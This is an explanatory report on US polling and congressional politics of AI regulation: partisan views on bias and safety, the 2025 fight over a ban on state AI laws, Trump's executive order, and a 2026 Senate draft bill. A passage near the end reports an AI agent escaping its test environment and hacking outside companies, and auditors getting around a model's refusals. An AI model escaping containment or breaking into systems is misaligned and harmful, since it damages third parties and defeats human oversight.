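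The gap between the parties was five points in both summer polls and more than 20 in both October polls. In between, Trump called the danger a hoax and an election campaign reached its height, so party cues may have widened the gap. But the October polls used different questions and samples. The Rutgers question set risk against innovation. The Georgia question set government against companies, and that wording alone could divide the parties if Republicans distrust government power. Measuring the effect of Trump's words would require asking the same question before and after September. Even so, 61% of Republicans in the Georgia poll, taken after his remarks, wanted the government to do more.

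A poll sponsored by the AI Policy Institute, which favours regulation, found that 68% of Americans supported a formal review process for advanced models, according to Twin Cities News Talk's *Bipartisan Support For Tighter AI Regulation* (2026). *Both Parties Agree on AI, Just Not Why* (2026), by the consultancy Penta, reports a 12-point gap between the parties in the institute's polling on safety reviews before release. In July, Baeza Garcia's *Artificial intelligence agency and safety rules have overwhelming support, poll shows* (2026) reported strong support from both parties for a federal AI agency and a test designed by the government.

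Penta's figures give little support to its claim that the parties agree about physical matters, such as where companies put data centres, and divide over abstract ones, such as whom to trust. The gap between the parties is 11 points on the siting of data centres, 13 on trust in government and 14 on fear of losing one's job. In Georgia, data centres divided the parties more than regulation did, with 79% of Democrats and 47% of Republicans opposed to building more.

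### A rule with a bias test in it

The most detailed evidence on a particular rule comes from *Americans on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), for which the University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation surveyed 1,202 adults between 30 July and 7 August 2025. The researchers explained each proposal and showed people arguments for and against it before asking them to decide.

Their main proposal would require tests of any new AI program that helps make important decisions about health care, banking, housing, education, jobs and similar matters. The government, or an outside body it approved, would check that the program followed regulations and professional standards, protected private data and resisted hacking. It would also check for unintended bias by race, gender, religion, age, sexual orientation or nationality. A program that failed could not go into general use.

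This requirement is far stronger than the hiring audit, and it combines fairness and security in one test. Yet 84% of Republicans and 81% of Democrats favoured it, compared with 63% of independents. Similarly, 82% of Republicans and 78% of Democrats supported a proposal to audit programs already in use, which also included a check for bias.

The answers to the separate arguments are more revealing than the totals.

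| Argument about the testing proposal | Democrats who found it convincing | Republicans who found it convincing |
|---|---|---|
| For: prevent harm in advance, as with new drugs | 86% | 83% |
| For: companies cut corners to beat competitors | 84% | 86% |
| For: faulty programs have wrongly accused people of fraud | 84% | 86% |
| For: companies have used AI against their own customers | 83% | 85% |
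| For: many programs treat some groups worse than others | 79% | 77% |
| Against: act only on clear evidence of a problem | 57% | 65% |
| Against: industry can test faster than government | 60% | 69% |
| Against: existing law already covers the harm | 60% | 66% |
| Against: the market will solve the problem | 54% | 66% |
| Against: officials could build their own values into the tests | 69% | 73% |

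Bias was the least convincing reason for the rule in both parties, although more than three-quarters of each accepted it. A sponsor would lose little by giving a different reason first, such as that some states took wages from innocent people because of fraud-detection software.

The most convincing objection, again in both parties, was that federal officials could insert liberal or conservative values into the tests. This resembles the conservative complaint about AI safety as social policy. Democrats found this objection much more persuasive than any other, perhaps because the officials would have been Trump's. The survey began a week after he signed the order on "woke AI". A bill that lets an independent body set the standards might therefore reassure some voters in both parties.

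The survey can't show whether the bias test reduced Republican support for the proposal, because everyone who judged the proposal saw it with the test included. The respondents came from online panels that people choose to join, and they read far more about AI policy than most voters will. They also seem to have agreed readily with what they read, since majorities found arguments on both sides convincing. The proposal carried no party label. Ron Wyden, a Democratic senator from Oregon, has sponsored a similar bill, and Republican support might have been lower if the question had mentioned him.

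Disclosure rules are even less controversial. In the Rutgers survey, 76% of adults said employers should disclose when AI evaluates workers or applicants, and fewer than 6% disagreed. If Republicans made up at least 30% of the sample, no more than a fifth of them could have objected. Colorado's legislators kept this kind of requirement when they replaced their discrimination law. About half of respondents said employers and other institutions should not use AI in such decisions at all, which goes further than requiring a hiring audit.

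### Local officials before and after ChatGPT

Elected officials may think differently from voters in the same towns. Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*, surveyed county, city and township officials twice with the same questions. The first survey, in spring 2022, had 524 respondents, and the second, a year later, had 504. OpenAI released ChatGPT between the two.

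Between the two surveys, support for government regulation of AI rose from 43% to 68% among Republican officials and from 75% to 84% among Democratic officials, narrowing the gap from 32 points to 16. The overall rise was statistically significant, but the difference between the parties' rises was not, so the narrowing could be due to chance. Both surveys came before Biden's executive order and Trump's promise to cancel it.

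The officials mostly agreed about what AI would do. Of the many effects surveyed, the parties differed significantly on only two, physical health and quality of life, and Republicans were slightly more pessimistic about both. They did not differ significantly on whether AI would increase bias and discrimination. They differed much more on what the government should do about AI. Hatz and colleagues call this polarisation, but strictly that term means a growing difference, and this one may have been shrinking.

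The survey also allows bias audits to be compared with other policies, which polls of the public rarely allow. The researchers scored each answer from −2 for strong disagreement to 2 for strong agreement. They coded Democrats as 0, independents as 1 and Republicans as 2, so the estimated gap between Democrats and Republicans is twice their estimate for party.

| Policy | Estimated party gap, in points on the scale |
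|---|---|
| Universal basic income | 1.7 |
| Higher corporate income taxes | 1.3 |
| Stronger social safety net | 1.1 |
| Rules on AI in parole and sentencing | 0.8 |
| Bias audits of hiring and promotion software | 0.8 |
| Government regulation of AI in general | 0.7 |
| Rules to make AI systems safe, robust and fair | 0.6 |
| Retraining for people who lose jobs to automation | 0.6 |
| Stricter data privacy rules | No significant gap |

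Democrats were more favourable wherever the parties differed. The officials split by party about as much on bias audits as on regulating AI in general, and far more on taxes and welfare. If Republicans objected to fairness itself, we would expect a clearly wider gap on audits. The results support the view that Republicans object to the size of government, and suggest that a sponsor who adds economic help to an AI bill should choose retraining over a basic income.

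The estimates are rough because each official saw only five of the fifteen policies, and the researchers used a statistical method to fill in the rest. The true gap on bias audits could plausibly be anywhere from 0.4 to 1.1 points, so fairness might still add something to the general dislike of regulation. The survey also had no questions about weapons tests or any other rule aimed at catastrophe. The closest question was about "safe, robust, and fair" systems, which combines both agendas.

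### Safety and bias as reasons to control a model

Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025) did ask about the two purposes separately in *What do people expect from Artificial Intelligence?* In March 2024, 1,756 Americans and 1,800 Germans rated how important several features were when they chose an AI service, from 1 ("not important at all") to 7 ("very important"). One feature was a set of measures to stop the AI from producing illegal, dangerous or harmful content. Another was an effort to reduce bias and treat groups fairly.

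| Feature | United States | Germany |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy and reliability | 6.02 | 5.14 |
| Safety | 5.65 | 5.29 |
| Reducing bias | 5.54 | 4.75 |
| Promoting an ideal picture of society | 4.55 | 4.43 |

Americans valued safety and bias reduction almost equally, while Germans clearly preferred safety. People in both countries were least interested in an AI that portrays society as it ought to be. That is the goal conservatives complain about most, so many people outside the right seem to share at least some of their doubts.

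Americans' views on the importance of reducing bias differed by ideology. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch asked people to place themselves on a seven-point scale from liberal to conservative. With age, sex, party and other factors held constant, people rated reducing bias 0.11 points less important for each step towards the conservative end, or about two-thirds of a point across the whole scale. For safety, the estimate was 0.04 points per step, too small to distinguish from zero.

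This is some of the best survey evidence that fairness divides Americans more than safety does, but it is modest. The margins of error for the two estimates overlap, so the real difference between them may be small. Being a Democrat made no significant difference to either rating once the researchers controlled for ideology. Sex mattered about as much as ideology, with women rating safety 0.69 points higher than men and bias reduction 0.53 points higher. The Americans answered in the first week of March, very soon after Gemini's historical errors had made bias correction look foolish.

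The study also concerned products rather than laws. A conservative who does not look for fairness when choosing a chatbot may not object to a hiring audit. "Safety" in the study meant blocking harmful content, which is different from preventing a catastrophe.

### When a party wins the presidency

If voters take their views from their leaders, opinion about AI should shift when a new president takes office. The most frequent measurements are in *Support for AI Development* (Jones, 2026). Since 18 April 2024, Jones's automated survey has asked 11 new people every day how much they agree with the statement "I support further development of artificial intelligence." By the end of May 2026, it had 8,551 respondents.

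Jones scored the answers from −3 to 3. Average support fell from 0.99 in the first 30 days of the survey to 0.46 in the last 30, still slightly favourable. From December 2024 onwards, average support was higher among Republicans than among Democrats. Over the whole period, the two parties' trends differed by more than chance would explain.

Trump had won the election a month before that date but had not yet taken office, so Republicans can't have been reacting to anything he had done as president. Jones hypothesizes that people support a powerful new technology more when their own party holds power in Washington. This would make sense if they expect the government to influence who benefits from it.

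The Rutgers surveys found a similar reversal. In late 2024, 56% of Democrats and 45% of Republicans had confidence in AI to act in the public interest. By the summer of 2026, 44% of Democrats and 56% of Republicans did. Majorities of both parties still wanted strict regulation. Control of the White House may therefore affect how people feel about AI more than whether they want it regulated.

Democrats' worry about AI had already risen under a Democratic president, so the change of president cannot be the only cause. Democrats may have turned against technology companies more than against the government, because several of the companies' leaders became close to Trump around the time of the election. The data also cover only one change of president, and with 11 respondents a day, each month's average for one party comes from perhaps a hundred people.

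Jones's hypothesis will get a partial test in January 2027, when Democrats take over Congress while Trump remains president. If the hypothesis is right and control of Congress matters much, support for AI development should recover among Democrats relative to Republicans. If only the presidency matters, the gap between the parties should last until at least 2029.

### Experiments on the content of a rule

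Researchers can separate the effect of a bill's content from the effects of its wording and sponsor by randomly assigning people different versions of a question, but not by asking everyone the same one. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Lundgren and Tallberg, 2026) reports an experiment of this type, conducted in December 2025 with 14,239 people in seven countries, including 2,012 in the United States.

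The researchers used a conjoint design, in which people choose between two imaginary proposals whose features vary at random. Each proposal put either safety or innovation first, relied on either the government or technology companies, and operated either nationally or internationally. Because the features varied independently, they could measure how much each one changed people's choices.

Safety had the largest effect. Across all seven countries, people were 12 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal that put safety first than one that put innovation first. The other two features had about a quarter of that effect. Americans preferred safety to innovation and government authority to self-regulation, but had no clear preference between national and international rules. Safety's advantage was about the same whether the proposals dealt with AI at work, in policing or in war.

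Left-right ideology did not change these preferences, but the test for ideology combined all seven countries, so the average could have hidden a division in the United States. The study also used "safety" as a general aim, so a Republican who imagined protection from terrorists and a Democrat who imagined protection from biased employers could have chosen the same proposal.

Another experiment, *Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns* (2024), tested whether Americans excuse deceptive uses of AI by their own party. Some respondents read about such uses by Democratic candidates and others about such uses by Republican candidates, and the survey also asked about AI regulation. One group of 1,477 respondents rated the Republican Party 5.4 out of 7 on average and the Democratic Party 2.45. Months before Trump returned to office, 41% of this group agreed that governments should immediately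 stop and forbid the development and use of powerful AI systems for the time being.

Neither experiment varied the number of harms that a policy covers. The nearest model is the climate study in which adding social justice measures reduced support among conservatives and moderates. A similar experiment on AI could give each person one of four bills at random:

- a weapons test for frontier models;
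- the same test with an audit of hiring software that compares men's and women's selection rates;
- the same test with an equally expensive audit that checks only whether the software reads applications correctly;
- the same test with protections for children who use chatbots.

If Republican support fell for the bill that compares men and women but not for the one that checks accuracy, fairness would be the likely cause. If support fell equally for both, the burden on employers would be the better explanation. The children's bill would show whether a different social harm could be added without losing Republican support. Among Democrats, the same comparisons would show how much support each addition gains.

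The researchers could then vary who endorses the bill. Within each group, they would tell a third of people that Trump supports it, another third that leading Democrats do, and the rest nothing. If Trump's endorsement made Republicans accept the hiring audit, leaders' endorsements would matter more than how much the bill covers.

Such an experiment needs a large sample. Suppose that 70% of Republicans support the weapons test alone. With the usual statistical standards (a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real effect), the number of people needed for each version is

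*n* = 7.84 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the shares who support the two versions. To detect a fall from 70% to 60%, researchers would need about 350 Republicans for each version. To detect a fall to 65%, they would need nearly 1,400. Four bills with three kinds of cue make twelve versions, or about 4,200 Republicans for the larger effect. An ordinary poll might include 400 Republicans. Split between two versions of a bill, they would reveal only a difference of about 13 points.

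### Why agreement among voters may not reach Congress

People who agree that somebody should regulate AI may disagree about who. In a Fox News poll of December 2025, 28% of voters chose the technology industry, 26% state governments, 24% Congress and 11% the president. A federal law that overrides state rules would divide people who want regulation, so senators who cite the same poll could vote on opposite sides of it.

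Neither party has much to gain from acting first. In April 2026, Fox News (2026) found that 51% of voters thought Democrats would handle AI better and 46% chose Republicans, a difference within the margin of error. According to The Washington Times (2026), an NBC News poll a few weeks earlier found that 33% thought both parties were inadequate on AI and another 24% saw little difference between them. In the AP-NORC poll, only about half of each party's supporters thought their party was better equipped to handle AI. In Petrocik's terms, neither party owns the issue. Both are therefore free to compromise, but either can also block a bill without giving up an existing advantage.

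Polls also count a mild preference and a strong one equally. Suppose 100 people vote in a senator's primary election, and 60 of them support a bill on AI testing but will choose a candidate for other reasons. Another ten oppose the bill and will vote against anyone who supports it. The remaining 30 don't care. A poll would show 60% support, yet the senator would lose ten votes by backing the bill and gain none. The senator would lose more if industry-funded advertisements turned some of the indifferent voters into opponents.

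Even the supporters might change their minds during a public dispute. In the Maryland survey, most Republicans found each argument against mandatory testing convincing, although a larger majority favoured testing after also reading five arguments for it. Voters who heard only the objections, from a president they trusted, might decide differently.

Members of Congress may also have different priorities from most of their voters. Lundgren and Tallberg found that well-educated people with high incomes and professional or managerial jobs favored safety over innovation less strongly than others did, although they were more willing to give authority to governments. Most members of Congress belong to this group. Congressional leaders can also keep a popular bill from reaching a vote, as Beyer complained.

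Finally, pollsters usually ask about a goal or a duty without mentioning penalties or costs. In June 2026 a House committee approved an AI security bill 29 to 0, and Senators Elizabeth Warren and Josh Hawley jointly demanded that data centres disclose their energy use. Penta expects that alliances like these could break up once legislators move from disclosure to enforcement. California's SB 53 seems to have lost most of its Republican supporters in much the same way.

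## What held both parties together against a ban on state AI laws

On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on state AI laws from President Trump's tax and spending bill. The ban, known as the moratorium, threatened laws on subjects as different as children's chatbots, imitations of singers' voices and discrimination in hiring. Anyone who cared about one of these subjects had a reason to oppose the ban, and unions, evangelical Christians, civil rights groups and Republican governors opposed it. The vote is the best example supporters of a broad agenda have of many causes winning together in Congress.

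### From a ban to a condition on federal money

The first version of the ban, which the House passed on 22 May 2025, would have barred states and local governments for ten years from enforcing any law "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems in interstate commerce, as quoted by the law firm DLA Piper. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reported that late changes exempted state laws with criminal penalties. The ban would still have covered new laws on AI in hiring, housing and government benefits, according to the Washington Examiner's *State-level AI regulation would be blocked by House-passed Trump agenda bill provision*.

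The vote was 215 to 214, largely along party lines, but it is weak evidence of how House members felt about AI because they were voting on a huge package of tax and immigration measures. In *AI Civil Rights Act*, a speech to the Senate, the Oregon Democrat Jeff Merkley (2025) complained that the ban was buried nearly 300 pages into the text.

Republican leaders wanted to pass the package through budget reconciliation to avoid a filibuster. Under the Byrd rule, senators cannot use reconciliation for provisions that mainly concern matters other than the budget, according to Inside Privacy. Ted Cruz of Texas, the Republican chair of the Senate Commerce Committee, therefore made the ban a condition of federal funding. At first, states that regulated AI would have lost access to a $42 billion broadband programme. Cruz later limited the condition to a new $500 million fund for AI infrastructure,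 according to Insurance Journal (2025).

The Senate parliamentarian, who advises on the rules, accepted the condition on 21 June. But it created a new problem for Cruz, because a senator with no opinion about AI could now object that rural constituents might lose their internet connections under the ban. Senator Cantwell argued that a loophole still put the whole $42 billion at risk, and campaigners spread the warning. Axios (2025) judged that the link to broadband had "backfired".

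### The compromise and its collapse

The Senate had 53 Republicans and 47 Democrats. Opponents of the ban needed 51 votes to strike it, so four Republicans would be enough if every Democrat joined them. The Texas Tribune named four senators as the ban's firmest Republican opponents: Hawley, Paul, Ron Johnson of Wisconsin and Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee. If Cruz won back one of them and lost nobody else, the ban would survive.

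Senator Ted Cruz chose to negotiate with Senator Marsha Blackburn, and on Sunday 29 June they announced a compromise that cut the ban from ten years to five. It exempted state laws on deceptive practices, children's safety online, child sexual abuse material, and the use of a person's name, image, voice or likeness. The last exemption was meant to protect Tennessee's ELVIS Act of 2024, which forbids unauthorised AI imitations of a performer's voice.

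The exemptions covered only laws that did not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems. That same evening, Arnold and Bullock (2025) argued in *The AI Moratorium*, a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI, that the ELVIS Act might not meet this condition. The act deals almost entirely with AI, so AI companies bear almost all of its burden. A court could easily call that disproportionate, and the act would then lose its exemption. Arnold and Bullock also expected that any company facing enforcement of a state law could sue to stop it.

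Supporters of the compromise read it differently. According to Reason, Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, argued that the new wording made the laws Blackburn cared about more likely to survive. R Street Institute's *The Blackburn-Cruz AI Regulatory Pause Compromise Offers a Path Forward* described the additions as examples of general laws that the ban would have spared anyway. No court ever had to decide who was right, but the doubt alone was damaging for Blackburn, who had promised to protect musicians.

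Opponents spent Monday pointing out the loophole. They included the ACLU, unions, songwriters and, on the right, Steve Bannon and the lawyer Mike Davis. Late that night, less than 24 hours after making the deal, Blackburn abandoned it and joined Cantwell in proposing an amendment to strike the whole provision, section 40012.

Senators voted after 4 a.m. on Tuesday. Loyalty to Trump evidently did not decide the issue for every Republican. According to Cruz, Trump had called the compromise "a terrific agreement", so Blackburn had acted against the president's known wishes. Seventeen Republican governors had made dissent easier by praising Trump's bill and his vision of American AI dominance in a letter that asked Congress to drop the ban, as CFO Dive reported.

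### What each opponent was defending

| Opponents | What they wanted states to be free to do |
|---|---|
| Blackburn and songwriters | Protect performers' voices and likenesses |
| Republican governors | Keep laws such as Arkansas's on sexually explicit AI images |
| Parents and child-safety groups | Regulate chatbots that harm children |
| ACLU and National Women's Law Center | Prevent discrimination in jobs, housing, credit and education |
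| AFL-CIO and dockworkers' union | Protect workers from automation and let people sue AI companies |
| Road-safety campaigners | Regulate self-driving vehicles |
| Americans for Responsible Innovation | Respond to problems that appear over the next ten years |

Most of these positions come from statements collected in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Markey File Amendment to Strip AI Moratorium from GOP Reconciliation Bill*. The ban's opponents didn't have to approve of each other's laws. A Nashville songwriter could oppose the ban to protect Tennessee's ELVIS Act, while the ACLU could oppose it to protect Colorado's law against algorithmic discrimination.

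This helps explain why the coalition grew so large. Its members ranged from the Teamsters and the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, to the National Association of Evangelicals, according to The Markup. Public Citizen, a consumer group that took part, counted 40 state attorneys general, 260 state lawmakers and more than 130 advocacy groups.

The NAACP and the Minnesota Family Council, a conservative Christian group, both signed a 27 June letter to congressional leaders that Encode, the youth group that also works on AI safety, helped lead. The signers wrote about sexualised chatbots, deepfake pornography, scams and protections for whistleblowers, and did not mention race or discrimination. Merkley, by contrast, attacked the ban in a speech devoted to civil rights. The NAACP could support both messages, but a conservative group could sign the letter without having to support Merkley's.

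The parents who opposed the ban included Megan Garcia, a Florida mother who is suing a chatbot's maker over her 14-year-old son's suicide. She wrote in a letter that the ban would let companies sell dangerous products with impunity. *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states* (Brown and O'Brien, 2025) quoted her letter alongside the objections of Republican governors.

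Loss of control and other catastrophic risks played a smaller part in the campaign. Americans for Responsible Innovation lobbied senators on states' rights and consumer protection, and its spokesman cited jobs and online safety as examples of future concerns. But another safety group, the Alliance for Secure AI, prepared advertisements for conservative audiences about AI "going rogue", using past warnings from Republican politicians, including Cruz.

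It is hard to say how much these groups contributed. Shakeel Hashim, editor of the newsletter Transformer, recalled in its article *Who really won the moratorium fight?* that he had just criticised AI safety advocates for losing every major policy fight when Blackburn changed her mind. Davis credited his own organisation and Bannon's programme, in remarks reprinted by The Dallas Express. Blackburn explained her objections to the deal but did not say who had convinced her.

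The civil rights groups in the coalition probably added few votes. Their influence is mostly with Democrats, who were trying to defeat the entire tax bill and had little reason to rescue one of its provisions. The Republicans who decided the outcome talked about children, artists and states' rights. In the notation used earlier, the civil rights groups' *G* was close to zero. The most encouraging part of the episode for supporters of a broad agenda is that the groups' *L* seems to have been close to zero too, because their presence did not stop Blackburn from joining the same side.

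### Blackburn's reasons and Cruz's warning

Cruz tried hard to use the civil rights groups' presence against the opposition. On the Monday he said the compromise protected consumers and artists without giving the left "a backdoor to push their woke social agenda". This was the conservative objection to AI safety, applied to state law. After the deal failed, he blamed China, California's Democratic governor, a teachers' union leader, and "transgender groups and radical left-wing groups" that wanted to "mandate woke AI". As Brown and O'Brien pointed out, he left out the Republican governors, attorneys general and legislators who had opposed him.

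Blackburn gave Republicans a conservative reason to vote against the ban. She said the deal could let big technology companies "continue to exploit kids, creators, and conservatives." When she accepted the deal a day earlier, she had spoken of "kids, creators, and other vulnerable individuals," according to PYMNTS. By replacing "other vulnerable individuals" with "conservatives," she cast the companies as opponents of the right.

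Her examples did not quite match the slogan. A week later, in *On AI, Congress Just Provided a Huge Win for Children, Creators* (Blackburn, 2025), she defended the ELVIS Act, Arkansas's laws on copyright and explicit images, and a North Dakota law against using robots and drones to stalk people. None of these laws protects conservatives in particular or concerns discrimination.

Cruz and Blackburn, both Republicans, were discussing the same text on the same day. Cruz's warning about a woke agenda did not keep Blackburn's support, and she could point to Republican states with AI laws of their own. In Texas, the governor had just signed one, and the Republican state senator Angela Paxton called Cruz's provision "federal overreach".

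This does not show that the charge of wokeness is weak in general. A senator who voted against the ban was only declining to stop Colorado from having a rule on discrimination, not voting for one. Cruz would have had a much easier case against a federal bill that applied Colorado's rule in Tennessee.

### How much the 99 votes prove

The final tally greatly overstates opposition to the ban. Cruz voted to strike the ban he had written. Axios (2025) reported that he had suggested adopting the amendment by voice vote, which leaves no record of individual positions, and that Blackburn insisted on a recorded vote. By then the ban had lost "virtually all support", according to StateScoop's *Senate kills off proposed moratorium on state AI law enforcement*. Thom Tillis of North Carolina, a Republican who opposed the wider tax bill, cast the only vote against the amendment.

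Soon after the vote, Chilson, who had defended the compromise, said that Republican leaders knew they had lost and wanted a unanimous result to reunite their senators for the vote on the whole package. He has a reason to play down his side's defeat, but the package's narrow margin supports his account. The package passed later that day by 51 to 50, with Vice President Vance breaking a tie. One more Republican defection would have defeated it, so the leaders could not risk a lasting quarrel about AI.

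Opponents of the ban also thought the contest had been close. Jim Steyer of the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media said that only hours earlier the ban had looked as if it might survive. The Maxwell School's summary, *Zhang Weighs In on the AI Moratorium Defeat in MIT Technology Review* (2025), calls the outcome a narrow defeat.

A fairer estimate of the coalition counts the 47 Democrats and the four Republicans who had openly opposed the ban, for a total of 51. Two more Republicans, Susan Collins of Maine and Lisa Murkowski of Alaska, would bring it to 53, though they may have signed on to the amendment only when it was sure to pass. By this estimate, the coalition included between 8% and 11% of Senate Republicans. That was enough to remove a provision from a budget bill, but far from the near-unanimity of the official result.

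This objection applies less to support outside the Senate. The 17 governors, a majority of the country's Republican governors, signed their letter on 27 June, when the ban still looked likely to pass and the White House wanted it. But governors tend to defend state power, so the letter is better evidence of their views on federal interference than of their views on AI.

### A second attempt in the defence bill

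The White House tried again in the autumn of 2025, seeking to add a ban to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill. Stopping the ban on the floor might then have required voting against money and authority for the armed forces. This time Trump publicly asked for the ban, and House Republican leaders backed him.

Many of the same opponents returned. On 25 November, 36 attorneys general from both parties wrote to Congress, according to their national association (NAAG, 2025). They warned about scams, "delusional" chatbot answers that could harm people's mental health, and highly inappropriate chatbot conversations with children, according to JURIST's *Attorneys general warn against blocking state AI regulation* (2025). Three Republican governors, Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, Spencer Cox of Utah and Ron DeSantis of Florida, criticised the plan in Bloomberg Government.

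John Thune, the Senate Republican leader, said both sides were "kind of dug in". According to the Washington Examiner's *Thune casts doubt on AI moratorium pushed by White House*, senators objected mainly because they supported states' rights and felt that Congress should write national rules before it blocked state ones. Congress left the ban out of the defence bill. This second failure is important because senators could not avoid attention by joining a lopsided vote, and because Trump had made his wishes clear but still could not get the ban into a bill that was certain to pass.

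### What Trump's order attacks and what it spares

On 11 December 2025 Trump signed Executive Order 14365, published in full in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). He complained that 50 sets of state AI rules are hard for companies to follow, that some state laws make developers build "ideological bias" into their models, and that some interfere with commerce beyond the state's borders.

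The only state law he named was Colorado's discrimination law, his example of ideological bias. He wrote that it "may even force AI models to produce false results" so that companies could avoid treating or affecting protected groups differently. That was a prediction about how companies would react, since the law as it then stood required reasonable care to prevent discrimination but did not specify what a model should output. A nervous company might still have altered accurate results to protect itself.

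The order does not overturn any state law, according to *Executive Order 14365*, a summary by the law firm Taft. Trump told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state laws in court. He told the Commerce Department to list the most onerous ones within 90 days. States on the list could lose some of their remaining broadband money, and agencies were to consider attaching similar conditions to other grants. He also asked his advisers to draft a federal law that would override conflicting state laws. Experts whom state legislators consulted in January 2026 expected lawsuits over the order itself, according to a memo by the Colorado General Assembly.

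Trump told his advisers that the draft law should leave three kinds of state law alone: those on child safety, on computing and data centre infrastructure (apart from general permitting reforms), and on how state governments buy and use AI. The advisers could add other subjects later. These exemptions apply only to the draft law, so they do not prevent the task force from suing a state over a child-safety law.

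| Proposal | What states stood to lose | Main exemptions |
|---|---|---|
| House, May 2025 | Enforcement of AI laws for ten years | Laws with criminal penalties |
| Senate, June 2025 | Federal broadband or AI money for ten years | Laws that apply to everyone, not just AI |
| Cruz–Blackburn, June 2025 | The same money for five years | Child safety, likeness and deceptive practices, if the burden on AI was not "undue or disproportionate" |
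| Order 14365, December 2025 | Lawsuits and some federal grants; later, the laws themselves | Child safety, data centres and state purchasing, in the draft law only |

Trump included child safety laws among the state laws to be spared, but not laws on catastrophic risk, so a narrow focus on catastrophe did not protect a state law. His order could even draw attention to California's SB 53, which makes frontier developers publish safety plans, because he asked the Commerce Department to look for laws that unconstitutionally force companies to disclose information. He did not spare artists' protections either, although he wrote that a national framework should respect copyright.

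The exemptions also suggest how a future ban could divide its opponents. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, recommends that Congress separate protections such as child safety and transparency from "Colorado-style ideological mandates." Cruz had tried something similar when he exempted the laws Blackburn cared about, but he failed partly because lawyers found that the exemptions might not work. If a new bill clearly protected children and artists, Blackburn and many of the parents' groups would have much less reason to defend laws like Colorado's. The ban's breadth did much to unite the 2025 coalition, since Cruz and the House had threatened the laws each group cared about at the same time.

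### Blocking a ban and writing a law

The Blackburn and Cantwell amendment could be three words long because its supporters only had to agree to reject the ban. After they won, Tennessee kept its voice law and Colorado kept its discrimination law. Leaving these laws to the states let supporters put off their disagreements. A national law would force them to agree on a single text, decide who must obey it, and settle whether states could go further.

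Suppose a chamber has 100 members. Forty want to keep state laws against discrimination by AI. Another 15 dislike rules on discrimination but want to keep state laws that protect children, and the other 45 want no AI laws. A ban on every state AI law faces 55 opponents and fails.

The same 55 members then try to write a federal law. If the bill covers both discrimination and children, the 15 vote no and it gets 40 votes. If the sponsors drop discrimination, the 15 come back, but 10 of the original 40 refuse to support the bill, and it gets 45. Neither version has a majority, much less 60 votes.

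Anyone who dislikes at least one effect of a proposal can join a coalition to block it, but a coalition to pass a law needs members who will accept the whole text. Vote trading makes passing a law easier, but only when objections are mild enough that members will tolerate a provision they dislike in return for one they want badly. Leicht's warning that the moratorium's opponents agreed on very little applies most to discrimination, where conservatives often have strong objections.

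The coalition's leaders already wanted different federal laws. Blackburn wanted Congress to pass the Kids Online Safety Act, protections for performers and a privacy law before it blocked state AI laws, and she was willing for those federal laws to override state rules. Cantwell wanted a national framework that would speed up American leadership while protecting consumers. Andrews reports in *US Senate abandons proposed state AI law moratorium as compromise falls through* that Cantwell opposed the compromise partly because of its effect on civil rights.

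The fight may still have made later cooperation easier. A bipartisan group of state legislators who work on AI told Andrews that the provision had "further united us" and that more joint action would follow. Civil rights groups and AI safety groups also both signed the 2026 workers' letter.

Democrats will hold 56 Senate seats from January 2027, so a bill they all support will need four Republicans to reach the 60 votes that overcome a filibuster. Opponents of the ban also needed four Republicans in 2025, when Democrats held only 47 seats but a simple majority was enough. But Blackburn, Hawley, Paul and Johnson could not be counted on to vote together for another bill. Paul, who opposed the ban, blocked an attempt to pass Blackburn's Kids Online Safety Act. The ACLU, which fought the ban alongside Blackburn, also opposes that act.

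## Whether a narrow federal bill could win both parties: the Senate talks of 2026

In 2026 three senators tried to write the kind of law that advocates of a narrow agenda recommend. John Thune, the Republican leader, Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat from Minnesota, and Ted Cruz, who had written the moratorium a year earlier, negotiated over a bill on catastrophic risks from the most advanced AI models. Reports on their draft do not mention hiring, jobs or children. The talks stalled in late September before the senators introduced a bill. Most accounts describe a disagreement over how much power the government should have over AI companies.

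### How the summer's incidents revived an old bill

Thune and Klobuchar had sponsored an AI bill in earlier years. It would have required companies to reduce the risks of their own systems, report serious risks from frontier models and plan how to deal with them (Kight, 2026, *Thune believes Trump is willing to listen on AI guardrails*). On 30 July, Klobuchar said that she and Thune would advance a bill "immediately" after the August recess (Whitford, 2026, *US AI bill on horizon with Senate leader as cosponsor*).

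By then the subject was urgent. *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes how an OpenAI agent escaped from a test environment and broke into several outside systems, including those of the AI company Hugging Face. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. Five days later OpenAI said that its agent was responsible and that the company had deliberately left safeguards off for the test. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had hacked three companies during cybersecurity tests because a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet.

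In early September, researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, saying that the people who build AI sincerely believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* on 10 September that the three senators might introduce their bill the following week. Her sources thought no other AI safety bill had a chance before 2027. "We never do anything until we have a holy heck moment," Senator Mark Warner told AP.

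### What the senators were drafting

The draft centred on a "duty of care", according to a Reuters report of 11 September, which would require developers to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. Three days later Reuters added that the commerce secretary might be able to ask a developer for evidence of reasonable precautions and send government auditors to test its products. Reuters could not find out what would count as "reasonable".

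Suppose a company is about to release a model that could help someone design a virus. The secretary asks what the company has done about the danger, and the company replies that it has trained the model to refuse such requests. Government auditors then get around the refusals in an afternoon. The negotiators wanted the government to be able to block the release in such a case, and the company to be able to challenge the decision in federal court. They had not settled how strong the government's power to block a release should be.

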